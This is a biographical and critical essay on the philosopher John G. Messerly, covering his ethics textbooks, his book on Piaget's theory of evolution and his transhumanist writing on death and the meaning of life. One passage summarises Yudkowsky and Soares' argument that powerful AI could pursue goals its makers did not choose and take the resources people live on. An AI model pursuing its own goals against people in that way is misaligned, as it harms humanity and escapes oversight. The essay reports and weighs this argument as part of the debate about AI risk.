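# John G. Messerly: philosopher, teacher and author of the blog Reason and Meaning

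## Education, teaching posts and the ethics textbook

John Gerard Messerly (born 1955) is an American philosopher who writes on evolution, technology, death and the meaning of life. He earned a doctorate in philosophy in 1992 and taught for many years at the University of Texas at Austin. His books include an ethics textbook, a study of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, and later works on human nature and the meaning of life. He also writes the blog Reason and Meaning, where he described himself in April 2026 as a retired philosophy professor.

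Much of Messerly's later work depends on transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. It is also a movement, which Ross (2019) describes in *Transhumanism* as cultural, philosophical and committed to radically enhancing human beings through technology. Speaking to Penn Today, Gary Purpura of the University of Pennsylvania used the concept more loosely, applying it even to a brain implant that restores a function lost through injury, which most people would call medicine. Messerly is interested in the more radical aim of defeating death. He says he was "an ardent transhumanist" in his early years and remains one to some extent.

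### Degrees and posts

Messerly (2014) summarizes his career in *New Affiliate Scholars*, a notice for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that had just appointed him. He lists a 1992 doctorate from Saint Louis University, a Jesuit university in Missouri, many years on the faculty at Austin in both the philosophy and computer science departments, and a then-current post as adjunct professor of philosophy at Seattle University.

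In a February 2026 blog post, Messerly recalled an independent study of Aristotle's *Metaphysics* from his graduate training. The work's main subject is substance, roughly the thing that stays the same while its properties change. Messerly brought it up to disagree, writing that he has always thought change fundamental and that he takes modern physics to describe events more than lasting things. He allowed that a defender of substance might be able to account for change too.

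The 2014 paragraph leaves out at least one job. When the ethics textbook came out, its author note, which the bookseller Ink Fish Books reproduces, listed Messerly as Assistant Professor of Philosophy at Ursuline College, a Catholic college in Ohio. That is the usual entry rank for a full-time academic in the United States. The author note to *Piaget's Conception of Evolution* (1996), which appears on the site of the online bookseller Fishpond, lists the same post. It also adds the textbook and articles in journals including *Southwest Philosophy Review* and *Philosophical Studies*, so it wasn't simply copied from the earlier note. Together, the notes make the Ursuline post fairly certain. Later biographies omit it, but short biographies often leave out early jobs.

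According to AbeBooks' author page *John G. Messerly*, he taught at Saint Louis University as well as studying there, but the page gives no date or rank. He may have taught as a doctoral student, as many do, or after the degree. Neither this page nor the author note to Messerly's *Philosophical Ethics* (2015) mentions Seattle University. The 2014 notice places him there at that time but gives little indication of how long he stayed, because universities typically hire adjuncts by the course or the term.

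The biographies give no dates for the Austin job, the longest of these, only "many years." Messerly probably held it between about 1996, when an author note still placed him in Ohio, and November 2014, when his notice referred to the Austin years in the past tense. His rank there is unknown, because "member of the faculty" could mean anything from a lecturer on a renewable contract to a tenured professor.

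### Philosophy in a computer science department

The 2014 notice describes the Austin teaching as courses on the ethical and philosophical implications of emerging technologies. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post about the book of that name, Messerly (2026) recalls teaching "Philosophical Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics" in the computer science department for many years. He used material by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, about what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, the problem of designing a machine whose goals stay good for human beings even after it has become more capable than they are.

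That choice of reading suggests a rather different course from the usual ethics class for programmers. The University of Texas at Austin's *Contemporary Issues in Computer Science* is an example of the usual kind. Its catalogue entry describes a three-hour, upper-division course for students who have passed an earlier computer science course with at least a C-minus. Most of the possible topics concern professional conduct and law, including software engineering ethics, safety and reliability, intellectual property, computer crime and constitutional questions. "Emerging technologies" and "philosophical issues" come last, and Messerly's title fits best with these. It is unclear whether his class ran under this course number or separately, as neither the catalogue entry nor his own recollections connect the two.

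Sarah Abraham, a computer science lecturer at Austin, told The Daily Texan (*Technical ethics*, 2018) that the university had offered an ethics elective called Contemporary Issues for many years, whereas Harvard and MIT were only then beginning to offer courses on ethics in technical fields. By then, Abraham and a fellow lecturer, Alison Norman, had added a one-hour course, Ethical Foundations of Computer Science, to introduce computing students to ethical questions and frameworks. A philosopher teaching there had students who might go on to build the systems they discussed, and who knew more about computing than about moral argument.

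Messerly has since come to doubt some of his earlier optimism about AI. The 2025 book that prompted his post, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that engineers cannot choose a powerful system's goals with present methods. They grow such a system by adjusting billions of numerical parameters whose functions they cannot read, and training favours systems that pursue goals because those systems score better. In their account, a superintelligent system that did not care about people would still have a use for the resources people live on. Messerly found the argument compelling but cautioned that the future is extraordinarily hard to predict.

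One of his supporting reasons is weaker than the argument it supports. Other things being equal, he would trust the two writers over the AI companies because only the companies have a financial motive to play down the danger. That is a fair reason to discount the companies' reassurances, but it does not make any of the book's premises more likely to be true.

A week later a reader objected that computers depend on a huge supply chain and could not keep it running without people. Messerly replied that the objection seemed reasonable, that the book's authors disagreed, and that he was not expert enough to have an opinion. Although he had taught the subject for years, his reply fits a rule he took from Bertrand Russell and quoted on the blog that April, that a layman should regard no opinion as certain where the experts disagree. Philosophers can work out what follows if a machine has goals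 of its own, but whether factories could run unattended is a question for engineers. It remains unclear how firmly Messerly can hold that the book's argument is compelling when he has no view on an objection that, if sound, would defeat its conclusion.

### *An Introduction to Ethical Theories*

Messerly's textbook, *An Introduction to Ethical Theories*, dates from his years in Ohio. The Texas A&M University library lists it as a 1995 book from University Press of America, in Lanham, Maryland. The bookseller Ink Fish Books gives a publication date of 20 December 1994 and a length of 166 pages, while the book database Bookwire gives January 1994. The December date fits the library's 1995, since publishers often print the coming year on books released in December. The January 1994 date looks like a placeholder or a mistake.

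Bookwire describes the book as a general introduction, and the first chapter assumes no knowledge of philosophy. It explains what philosophical thinking is, what the subject covers, what value it has, and what makes an approach to ethics philosophical. The second chapter covers "various impediments to ethical theory", and the description lists seven: nihilism, determinism, scepticism, relativism, emotivism, egoism and divine command theory.

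The word "impediments" matters here. An ethical theory tries to state in general terms what makes acts right or wrong, and to give reasons for the answer. Each of the seven, in its standard sense, threatens that project at some point:

- Nihilism denies that there are any moral truths for a theory to state.
- Emotivism treats a sentence such as "stealing is wrong" as an expression of feeling, neither true nor false.
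- Scepticism allows that there may be moral truths but denies that anyone can know them.
- Relativism makes moral truth depend on the society or the person, so that no theory could hold for everyone.
- Determinism is the claim that earlier causes fix every event, including every choice. If that means nobody could ever have acted otherwise, it becomes hard to see the point of telling people what they ought to have done.
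- Egoism comes in two forms. As a claim about psychology, it holds that people only ever pursue their own interest, which would make any demand for sacrifice idle. As a claim about ethics, it holds that they ought to.
- Divine command theory holds that an act is right because God commands it.

The last of these, like the ethical form of egoism, does not obviously belong on the list, because it looks like a theory of ethics in its own right and many believers hold it as one. The case for calling it an impediment goes back to a question in Plato's *Euthyphro*, which in modern terms is whether God commands an act because it is right or the act is right because God commands it. If God commands it because it is right, its rightness comes from something other than the command, and the philosopher still has to find out what. If it is right because God commands it, ethics is only a matter of learning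 what the commands are, and cruelty would have been right if God had commanded it. Defenders reply that a loving God could not command cruelty. Critics answer that the problem remains, because the goodness of being loving then has to rest on something other than a command.

Discussing divine command theory in a chapter on obstacles, before the constructive work begins, presupposes that ethics can proceed without religious authority. A teacher at a Catholic college might well do this without hostility to religion, since the natural law tradition, which is central to Catholic moral thought, also holds that human reason can discover a good deal about right and wrong without revelation.

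Messerly covered the same material again twenty years later in *Philosophical Ethics: Theory and Practice*. According to the retail listing, Puget Sound Publishing released the 222-page book in late 2015. The blurb in IEET's *John Messerly publishes a New Book* groups the material differently. Egoism, relativism and divine command theory are now among the "major ethical theories of the Western philosophical tradition", each with its strengths and weaknesses. The others are natural law, the social contract (morality as rules that people would agree to live under), deontology (duties that hold whatever the consequences), utilitarianism (the greatest overall welfare), existentialism and evolutionary ethics. Perhaps Messerly had come to think the first three deserved consideration as theories in their own right, or perhaps whoever wrote the blurb just wanted a single list.

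The later book also has a wider scope. It covers abortion, euthanasia and biotechnology, discusses death and whether future technologies might defeat it, and ends with a view of the meaning of life. Messerly's transhumanist writings share these concerns, but the book is still a survey of ethics.

Evolutionary ethics, the last theory on the 2015 list, is the one closest to Messerly's other work. It uses the history of living things to explain morality and, in its more ambitious forms, to guide how people live. The standard objection is that this commits the naturalistic fallacy of inferring what people ought to do from what nature does. In April 2026 Messerly reprinted on his blog an essay by the neuroscientist W. Alex Foxworthy, adding his own notes in brackets. Foxworthy (2026) argues in *The Arrow and the Leap* that the universe has built ever more integrated structures, from atoms to civilisations,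 and that this gives any intelligent being a rational direction to follow. Messerly noted that the claim runs into the naturalistic fallacy, but added that he had "never been convinced that this famous fallacy really is a fallacy". His note gives no argument for this, and readers who find the objection persuasive will want one. Cancers and parasites are also products of nature, and Foxworthy has to set them aside as failures of integration before he can derive from the history of the universe a direction anyone would want to follow.

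## The study of Piaget's theory of evolution

Jean Piaget (1896–1980) is famous for his research on how children learn, but he began as a zoologist. In his 1992 dissertation, *Piaget's Conception of Evolution*, Messerly treats the research on children as a bridge between Piaget's two main interests, biological adaptation and human knowledge. Messerly reads Piaget as holding that living things organise themselves, and that this capacity directs both their biological and their cognitive evolution towards increasing equilibrium.

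In the summer of 1996, Rowman & Littlefield published the 166-page book that followed, adding the subtitle *Beyond Darwin and Lamarck*. The history of science bibliography IsisCB lists a foreword to the book by Richard J. Blackwell, a philosopher at Saint Louis University. It also lists a 1996 article by Messerly on Piaget and the problem of scientific change.

### Between Lamarck and Darwin

Darwin's theory starts from the fact that members of a species differ. Some differences help individuals leave more offspring, and these differences spread if the offspring inherit them. An organism's needs do not influence which differences arise. A colder climate favours thick fur once some animals have it, but does not make thick fur more likely to appear.

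Jean-Baptiste Lamarck (1744–1829) had given the animal's own response a larger role in evolution. According to Friel's summary in *What Can Piaget Offer Lonergan's Philosophy of Biology?* (2015), he thought that animals facing new needs develop new structures and pass them on to their offspring. According to *More misguided critique of the modern theory of evolution* (2026), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, Lamarck was one of the first naturalists to suggest that life evolved from simpler ancestors by natural processes, but he was completely wrong about what drove the change.

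The biologist August Weismann made this very hard to believe. As Burman (2019) explains in *Development*, Weismann showed that only sperm and egg cells carry information into the next generation, so an animal's efforts to change its own body cannot directly affect what its young inherit. This was a problem for psychologists who wanted action and learning to matter in evolution. In 1896 one of them, James Mark Baldwin, offered a mechanism that Darwinians could accept. Animals that learn to cope with a new danger survive, which gives selection time to build up inherited traits that serve the same purpose. Burman considers Baldwin the main influence on Piaget among figures readers still know.

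Piaget also wanted a middle way between Lamarck's and Darwin's theories. Messerly calls Piaget's first attempt a version of interactionism, meant as a critique of both. The general idea is that new forms come from the interaction between an active organism and its environment, and neither produces them alone. Piaget took a similar approach to knowledge. Campbell (2006), in *Jean Piaget's Genetic Epistemology*, describes his lifelong effort to explain mental development without relying on innate ideas or treating the mind as a product of its environment.

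### The pond snails

Piaget's evidence came from molluscs. He was a recognised specialist by 17 and took his doctorate in 1918 with a survey of the molluscs of the Swiss canton of Valais. His last paper as a professional biologist, in 1929, was a study of the pond snail *Limnaea stagnalis* more than 250 pages long.

The snails Piaget studied have elongated shells in calm water. According to SUNY Cortland's *A Biological Theory of Knowledge*, when Piaget moved snails to turbulent, rocky shores, they developed globular shells. *Overcoming mind-brain dualism* (Ratcliff, Tau and Burman, 2020) adds that these changes later became stable and heritable. Piaget concluded that the capacity to adjust was itself hereditary, writing that "plasticity is a character like any other". He called the shell the most authentic psychological document we have about its owner's history.

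To Piaget the snails suggested that an organism's active response could come first and the hereditary change afterwards. Standard biology can explain the same facts in three ways, depending on what happens to the offspring:

- The simplest explanation is that one set of genes builds different shells in different water. To check, a biologist would raise the young of the rough-water snails in a calm tank. If their shells come out elongated, nothing hereditary has changed.
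- If the shells stay globular, selection may have done the work. Some snails in the original population may have carried genes for rounder shells. If those snails survived the waves better, their descendants would come to dominate the shore.
- Plasticity and selection can also work together, in what the British biologist Conrad Waddington called genetic assimilation. Rough water prompts most of the snails to grow rounder shells, but some respond more readily than others because of their genes. If the readiest do best, those genes accumulate over the generations, until the snails grow round shells even in calm water.

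In genetic assimilation, a change that began as a response to the environment becomes inherited. This resembles Lamarck's theory, but the snails don't pass on anything they acquired. Their offspring inherit the genes the parents were born with, and selection changes how common those genes are. Ratcliff and his co-authors credit Piaget with first describing the phenomenon, years before Waddington named it. This gives Piaget a real claim to priority, though describing a pattern is different from showing what causes it.

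The remaining disagreement is quite narrow. A Darwinian can accept that the snail's response comes first and even that it affects which genes later succeed. But in Friel's account, Piaget also saw genetic variations as responses to problems set by the environment. On the standard view, the variations arise whether or not they would solve anything. Both views predict globular shells that eventually breed true, so shell measurements cannot distinguish between them, however many generations they cover. Piaget would have needed evidence that the relevant mutations appear more often in rough water than in calm.

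### From equilibration to construction

From the 1920s Piaget studied children, and he brought his biological ideas to that work. Messerly traces Piaget's thinking from his early interactionism to "reflective abstraction" and then to a mature theory of "constructive" evolution. All of this belongs to what Piaget called genetic epistemology. "Genetic" here refers to development, not genes, and Campbell translates the phrase as a developmental theory of knowledge. Its central claim, according to Campbell, is that we cannot understand what knowledge is without understanding how people acquire it.

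Piaget knew that many philosophers would object, because they study knowledge as it stands now and leave its development to historians and psychologists. Piaget (1968) replied that scientific knowledge is always changing, so there is no finished state to study. That is a good answer to anyone who treats present-day science as final, but it doesn't show that a theory's history is relevant to whether the evidence supports it, which is what most of the objectors cared about.

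Friel illustrates the biological model with eating. An animal breaks food down until it becomes part of the body, which Piaget called assimilation. It also has to open its mouth and chew in a way that suits the food, which he called accommodation. Minds do something similar. At just under three months, Piaget's son Laurent discovered that he could shake some rattles tied to his wrist with string by moving his right arm. Piaget concluded that the baby had formed a scheme, a way of getting a certain result in a certain kind of situation. A baby who then tries the same movement on a new toy assimilates the toy to the scheme. If the toy needs a gentler pull, the scheme has to accommodate.

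Equilibration is the process by which an organism or mind reorganises itself into a more stable state in response to a disturbance. One of Piaget's tests illustrates this kind of change. He showed children ten toy dogs and five toy cats and asked whether there were more dogs or more animals. Most children under six said more dogs. Older children generally said more animals and could justify their answer. In Piaget's terms, they had acquired a logical structure in which dogs and cats together make up the larger class of animals. They could then answer the same kind of question about flowers or furniture without counting.

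Piaget argued that people gain some knowledge through reflective abstraction, by drawing it from the structure of their own actions. He liked the example of a child who counts pebbles in a row from left to right, then from right to left, then in a circle, and gets the same total each time. The pebbles have a colour and a weight, but they have no order until the child gives them one. The child therefore learns that the order of counting doesn't affect the total from arranging and counting the pebbles.

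In the mid-1960s Piaget began to doubt the stages of development that had made him famous, and focused more on the processes behind them. He also applied equilibration much more widely. In what he called his "hazardous hypotheses", which Burman examines in detail, he proposed that the same constructive process drives both individual development and the evolution of species, and that chance plays only a marginal part in either.

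Burman illustrates the biological half with one of Piaget's own cases, the move of fish onto land. In the standard account, mutations change bodies, and the changed bodies let animals colonise new places. Piaget thought the fish first behaved in a new way, and the bodily changes that suited life on land came later. He asked whether anyone could believe that specialised organs such as wings and hands had formed independently of the behaviour they serve. A Darwinian can answer that selection would favour any variation that helped a fish already spending time in the shallows, so behaviour can come first even though the mutations are random.

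### Messerly's verdict

Messerly ends the dissertation by judging Piaget's conclusions about evolution well-founded, while conceding that "the details of his biological theorizing are suspect". He argues that observation overwhelmingly confirms that the structures of each person's thinking evolve, and that the history of science resembles that process closely enough for one evolutionary analysis to cover both. He therefore affirms that "evolution is a constructive, rational, and orderly process whereby mind adapts to reality".

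The concession about biology is fair. Methods based on internal anatomy were already replacing Piaget's way of classifying molluscs by their shells when he finished his doctorate. His colleague Jean-Blaise Grize, a logician, later remarked that Piaget's thinking had deep roots in biology but ignored the activity of the brain.

The rest of the verdict depends on what Messerly means by "evolution". If he means only how minds develop, his evidence is relevant and the claim is plausible. But the theory he attributes to Piaget also covers organisms, and there the argument has a serious gap. Even if Piaget was right about everything he observed in children, natural selection acting on random variation could still have produced animals that learn by construction, just as it produced animals that see. Piaget and a Darwinian would expect the same results from the dogs-and-animals test, so those results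 cannot favour either account of how species change.

Learning and evolution also preserve their results differently. A child who works out that there are more animals than dogs keeps the discovery in memory. A species can keep a change biologically only through heredity, and Weismann's work implies that what an animal learns in its lifetime is not inherited. The history of science can't connect learning to evolution, because scientists do pass on what they learn, through books and teaching. In that respect science resembles evolution as Lamarck imagined it. A close parallel between children and scientists would be evidence about two kinds of learning, but would have little bearing on how snails evolve.

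Piaget's best reply is that minds are part of nature. In *Biology and Cognition*, he describes cognitive mechanisms as an extension of the self-regulation found throughout living bodies. If he is right, it would not be surprising if digestion and thought followed the same principles. But his account concerns how an individual organism works. Whether a lineage changes over thousands of generations by the same principles is a separate question, and most biologists would say that selection produced self-regulation itself.

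So the claim about species needs evidence from biology, but Messerly calls Piaget's biology suspect. Later research gives Piaget some support. Burman points to 2003 work by the biologist Mary Jane West-Eberhard as a sign that biologists now recognise developmental plasticity as an important driver of evolutionary change. This makes it more credible that an organism's response can come first and genetic change follow, but it does not show that chance plays only a marginal role or that evolution moves towards equilibrium.

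Even apart from biology, the parallel with the history of science is open to question. *Genetic Epistemology and Piaget's Philosophy of Science* (2006) compares Piaget's view of scientific progress, which rests on equilibration, with that of Thomas Kuhn, the historian who described science as passing through revolutions. The paper concludes that Piaget's analysis exposes weaknesses in Kuhn's account of discontinuous change. Some cases from physics support Piaget. Relativity reorganised mechanics but kept Newton's laws as an approximation for slow-moving objects, much as an older child keeps what a younger one knew and fits it into a larger system. But chemists simply gave up phlogiston, the substance they had thought burning things release.

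Children also have the help of adults who already know the answer, while scientists at the edge of research have no one who does. Piaget himself had to withdraw one parallel between child development and human history. Campbell reports that in the 1920s Piaget thought people in "primitive" societies reasoned exactly like European preschoolers. By the 1940s he accepted that adults in those societies think like adults. The mistake shows how easily a theorist who expects a parallel can find one, though it does not discredit every such comparison.

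### Reception

Leslie Smith, a Piaget scholar at Lancaster University, reviewed the book in *The Quarterly Review of Biology* in June 1998. A bookseller's page quotes the review as praising a "masterful critique" in the final chapter and an "elegant statement of the incompatibility between evolutionary and developmental epistemology". Evolutionary epistemology usually explains the growth of knowledge by variation and selection, in which ideas compete and the fittest survive. If Messerly found this incompatible with Piaget's approach, then "beyond Darwin" suits the book's title, and he saw Piaget as offering a rival to Darwinian accounts of knowledge, where others have tried to combine the two. Booksellers tend to quote only praise, so these excerpts don't show whether Smith had reservations.

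The author biography on the website Live Forever Club describes the work as a *Choice* Outstanding Academic Book. *Choice* reviews academic titles for libraries, and according to Choice's *Outstanding Academic Titles*, its annual list contains about a tenth of the roughly 5,000 works it reviews each year. The list was called "Outstanding Academic Books" until 2000, so the biography uses the right name for the period. The biography is the only support for the honour, which the publisher's synopsis of Messerly's book does not mention. The synopsis calls the book the first full-length study of Piaget as a philosopher and evolutionist. The wording is careful, because Michael Chapman had already published *Constructive Evolution*, on the origins and development of Piaget's thought, in 1988.

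The invitation to write the chapter "Piaget's biology" for *The Cambridge Companion to Piaget* (2009) is better evidence of Messerly's standing. Müller, Carpendale and Smith edited the volume, and Smith had reviewed Messerly's book eleven years earlier. Cambridge's web page for the chapter lists the three editors in place of the author, but the volume's table of contents credits Messerly.

In the summary of *Piaget's Biology*, Messerly presents the research on children as a way to answer the philosophical question of whether the relation between organisms and their physical environment has a parallel in the relation between minds and what they know. Piaget found the parallels striking, and eventually proposed that organisation, adaptation, assimilation, accommodation and equilibration occur in both. This proposal is easier to defend than the dissertation's conclusion, since bodies and minds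 could share all five processes whatever the cause of evolution. Messerly's interest in evolution later widened to include technology and the cosmos.

Burman names Messerly first among the historians who have dealt with the trouble Piaget's biology caused developmental psychologists, and cites both Messerly's 1996 book and his *Companion* chapter on how badly that biology fitted their image of Piaget as a psychologist. Burman thinks the neglected ideas deserve another look now that biologists are again studying how development affects evolution. *Piaget, Pedagogy, and Evolutionary Psychology* (2003) cites the book for the point that Piaget was deeply influenced by teleology, the idea that a process aims at an end. The paper describes him as a committed evolutionist but not a Darwinian, and argues that modern evolutionary theory is incompatible with his view that cognitive evolution moves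 towards a goal.

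## Writings on technology, death and the meaning of life

By 2003, seven years after his book on Piaget, Messerly was writing about what might come after human beings. He was answering "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an April 2000 essay in *Wired* by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) were threatening to make humans an endangered species.

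### The reply to Bill Joy

Joy compared these technologies with nuclear weapons. Only large governments could build a nuclear bomb, because it was complex and expensive and its materials were hard to get. The newer technologies might need little more than knowledge and ordinary equipment, so a small group could do damage on a similar scale. Unlike a bomb, engineered organisms and tiny machines might also copy themselves. Joy also worried that if computers became more intelligent than people, humans might lose control of the future to robots, or to the few rich people who owned them.

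Joy wrote that "the only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment" (quoted in Danaylov, 2010, *Bill Joy At TED*). He meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies, and even the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. Herzfeld (2017), in *Introduction: Religion and the New Technologies*, describes this as a call for a moratorium on research in three fields, and lists artificial intelligence where Joy had listed robotics.

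Messerly (2003) replied in *I'm glad the future doesn't need us: a critique of Joy's pessimistic futurism*, published in *Computers and Society*, the journal of an Association for Computing Machinery interest group. The main title makes sense as a response to Joy's worry about robots. If more capable beings gradually take over from humans, a transhumanist can regard them as humanity's successors and be glad. But an engineered plague that killed everyone would leave no successors. To answer that part of Joy's case, a critic has to show that giving up the research would fail or would do more harm than it prevented.

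Other critics tried to show this. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the transhumanist philosopher Max More called Joy's thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic and denied that people lose their humanity by choosing to become more capable. The inventor Ray Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that bioengineered treatments had been cancelled because someone might misuse the same methods. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid compared Joy's forecast with those of the 1950s, when enthusiasts expected a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse. They thought Joy had considered the technology but left out the ways societies control it.

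These are good reasons to reject a blanket ban, but narrower limits are harder to dismiss. Governments agreed to ban biological weapons in the 1970s, and most seem to have complied, though the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme in breach of the treaty. Both Joy's opponents and his defenders can therefore cite the treaty's record.

### *The Meaning of Life*

Messerly's next large project was a survey, *The Meaning of Life: Religious, Philosophical, Scientific, and Transhumanist Perspectives* (Messerly, 2013), which covers contemporary theologians, philosophers and scientists in 362 pages. According to an online review, the book discusses nearly 100 thinkers and sorts them by the kind of answer they give, including nihilistic, agnostic, theistic and non-theistic answers. It then considers what death means for the question, what would change if science eliminated death, and how the question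 looks in light of the whole history of the cosmos.

The reviewer begins by noting that instinct might explain why people go on living, but not why they should. A book on the meaning of life has to address the second question.

Philosophers in the English-speaking analytic tradition long avoided the meaning of life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* reports a suspicion that the question is confused, like asking what the colour red tastes like. The first version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life*, in 2007, cited nearly all the analytic literature on the subject, but there is now far too much for one entry. Messerly's survey came out while this literature was growing, and it covered more than analytic philosophy.

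Messerly finds religious answers about the meaning of life inadequate. He argues that they depend on doubtful assumptions about a supernatural realm, and asks, even if those assumptions are true, "how does being a part of some god's plan give my life meaning?" The Christian philosopher William Lane Craig discussed this passage on the Reasonable Faith podcast episode *Transhumanism and the Meaning of Life*. He objected to the lowercase "g", which he thought put the God of monotheism in the same category as the gods of polytheism. The distinction matters because parents, governments and a god like Zeus can have bad plans for people. Craig's God is perfectly good, so a believer can say that God's plan is worth belonging to. Messerly could still ask what makes the plan worthwhile for the person who is part of it.

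The same difficulty affects his own answer. According to the publisher's description, the book ends with a verdict on whether life is ultimately meaningful, and Messerly (2015) gives a tentative one in *Cosmic Evolution and the Meaning of Life*, an article for IEET. In his view, life's purpose is to loosen the limits on what we can be, or remove them altogether where we can, and to add to the world's knowledge, love, beauty and meaning. In practice this includes being better friends and parents and caring for the planet. All life will have been deeply meaningful if our descendants succeed and we are somehow part of the result, but it won't have been fully meaningful if they fail. On this view, we know how life could be ultimately meaningful but not whether it is.

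A reader can ask how having a part in this particular project gives anyone's life meaning. Messerly's view has an advantage over the believer's here, because nobody assigns the project and people can take it up for their own reasons. But the project's authority then depends on those reasons, and Messerly states the purpose of life without arguing for it. Someone who thinks a good life means accepting certain limits will find no reason in the article to change their mind.

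Messerly is more careful about whether the project will succeed. He had concluded in an earlier paper that there are good reasons to doubt that a more meaningful reality is unfolding, and most of the academics who wrote to him thought this too cautious. One European philosopher suggested that most people would be better off believing in a grand cosmic vision and that scepticism should be left to scholars. Messerly didn't take this advice and kept both his hope and his doubt, because science and technology might bring a utopia, a dystopia or our destruction. This position is much more guarded than that of his dissertation, which affirmed that evolution is a constructive and rational process.

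### The IEET and the Brussels group

On 21 November 2014, IEET announced that it had appointed Messerly and Amon Twyman, an activist trained in cognitive science, as Affiliate Scholars. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the bioethicist James Hughes had founded the institute in 2004. It calls its position "technoprogressive". According to IEET's *2024 Progress Report & 2025 Plans* (2024), this means that technological progress can improve human life as long as the technologies are safe and everyone has fair access to them. The institute defends people's right to enhance themselves but wants democratic governments to regulate the means of enhancement.

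The title of Affiliate Scholar seems to be more a form of recognition than a job. IEET created the programme in 2010 to build closer ties with scholars whose work it admired and wanted to promote. The first six included two doctoral students and the head of a healthcare services company, and the launch notice mentions neither duties nor pay. IEET's postdoctoral fellows, however, have to teach, publish and help organise conferences.

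Messerly was also an affiliate member of the Evolution, Complexity and Cognition Group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in Belgium. Evolution and cognition were also subjects of his work on Piaget. In the 2014 notice, Messerly said he was currently interested in how technological and cosmic evolution shed light on the meaning of life.

It is unclear whether either affiliation continues. The IEET was still appointing Affiliate Scholars in September 2015 (IEET, 2015), and a Live Forever Club profile of Messerly, last updated in May 2019, lists both as current. IEET's 2024 report describes its fellows and programmes at length but doesn't mention Messerly or any Affiliate Scholars. The Affiliate Scholar programme may have ended, or the institute may have had no news of it to report.

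### "Death should be optional"

On 16 November 2014, five days before the IEET announcement, the online magazine Salon published Messerly's essay *Death should be optional*. He begins by saying that, as a non-scientist, he cannot judge whether technology will defeat death, but he thinks there are now plausible scenarios in which it does. He asks whether individuals should choose immortality if they could, and whether societies should pay for the research.

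He also says Joy considers such technologies feasible but morally reprehensible. This isn't quite fair, because Joy mainly objected that they are dangerous.

Messerly calls the answer about individuals straightforward. Autonomous people, he says, have a right to choose for themselves. If a pill that stops ageing becomes available, or a way to move their consciousness into a younger body, a robot or a virtual world, they should be free to accept it and equally free to refuse and die.

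This is a strong argument for liberty, but he asked whether people *should* choose immortality and answers that they should be *allowed* to. A person standing in the pharmacy already has permission and wants to know whether taking the pill is wise. The argument also works best for an adult whose treatment affects nobody else. In *Design-a-kid*, McKibben (2003) quotes an advocate of engineering children who expects parents to choose traits that suit their own temperaments, so that a devout parent might want an even more religious child. If long life required changes to an embryo, the person who lived with the results would not have chosen them.

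Messerly admits that public funding is harder. His main argument is that societies spend vast sums on entertainment, and that scientific research is clearly a better investment. Perhaps it is, but much of the spending on entertainment is private, and a government with a research budget has to compare work on ageing with work on malaria or dementia. He adds that the issue won't matter once science has defeated death, because almost everyone will choose to live. But a government has to decide whether to fund the research before anyone knows if it will work.

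Messerly repeatedly predicts in the essay that people would surely rush to buy a pill that extended life, since they already spend money on vitamins with little evidence behind them and endure costly treatment for a few more months of poor health. He is probably right. He also concedes that the "virtual inevitability" of life extension does not imply that it is desirable, and this concession matters more than he allows. People's choices are some evidence of what is good for them, especially if they are well informed and don't regret those choices. However, Levin (2024), in *The Less Visible Side of Transhumanism Is Dangerously Un-radical*, argues that transhumanism, for all its radical aims, reflects attitudes already present in the wider culture. If she is right, a rush for the pill would show how common those attitudes are, and critics who think them mistaken would have no reason to change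 their minds.

Choices that are sensible for each person can also add up to something nobody wanted. Messerly puts the number of deaths at 150,000 a day, or about 55 million a year. If all deaths stopped, the population could stay level only if people stopped having children. With about 130 million births a year, it would grow by roughly 1.6% annually. That is slower than in the late 1960s and not an immediate catastrophe, but the population would still double within a present-day lifetime, and no individual buying the pill would have any reason to take that into account.

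### Kass, Fukuyama and McKibben

Messerly responds to three opponents, including Leon Kass, who chaired George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics. Kass fears that biotechnology will become a substitute for the traditional virtues, and regards mortality as a blessing in disguise. Messerly replies that Kass also opposed in vitro fertilisation, which had none of the dire consequences he predicted. That is a reason to distrust Kass's forecasts, but it has little bearing on his view of mortality, which is a judgement about what makes a life good. A defender of Kass could say that people commit themselves to a marriage or a piece of work partly because they can't do everything, and that children matter to their parents partly because they will take the parents' place.

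Messerly's more general replies are stronger here. He argues that something isn't good just because it is natural, and that we already live unnaturally long lives, since for most of history it was natural to die before 30. The first point is right, but the second is misleading, because deaths in childhood pulled down the average lifespan, and people who reached adulthood often lived into their fifties or sixties. Medicine has mostly helped more people reach old age and has done much less to extend it. So the lack of complaints about modern lifespans is little evidence of how people would find a life of 500 years.

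Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford, worries that unequal access to enhancement would undermine liberal democracy, and that nobody knows what modifying human nature would do. Messerly's only reply about inequality is a remark in brackets that there is plenty of it today. IEET gives a better answer, that treatments should be made available to everyone, perhaps through universal health plans. Messerly also asks why human nature should be sacrosanct when it has produced so much slaughter, and says we can surely improve on the work of mutation and selection. But Fukuyama can accept that human nature is badly flawed and still advise caution, since people with that same nature would do the redesigning.

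Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, admits the attraction of a technological utopia but would not trade his life for it, even to become godlike. He prefers fragrant leaves, a cool breeze and the autumn colours. This world is not perfect, he says, "But enough, just enough. And us in it." Messerly replies that posthumans, beings so changed that they would no longer be recognisable as human, might enjoy freedom from disease, far greater intelligence, more capacity for love and art, and states of consciousness that present brains cannot reach. He then asks us to imagine Lincoln, Newton or Shakespeare enriching the world for centuries. But the technology would also have been available to Stalin, whose death in 1953 greatly benefited the Soviet Union.

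Messerly would say that McKibben can decline. The best reply is that declining would not get McKibben what he wants. "And us in it" refers to a life shared with other people who grow up, age and make room for their children. If nearly everyone else becomes posthuman, as Messerly predicts, McKibben can keep his own body but not that world, and those who come after him can't choose it either. So the argument from individual choice gives more protection to a way of life that one person can choose alone than to one that requires other people.

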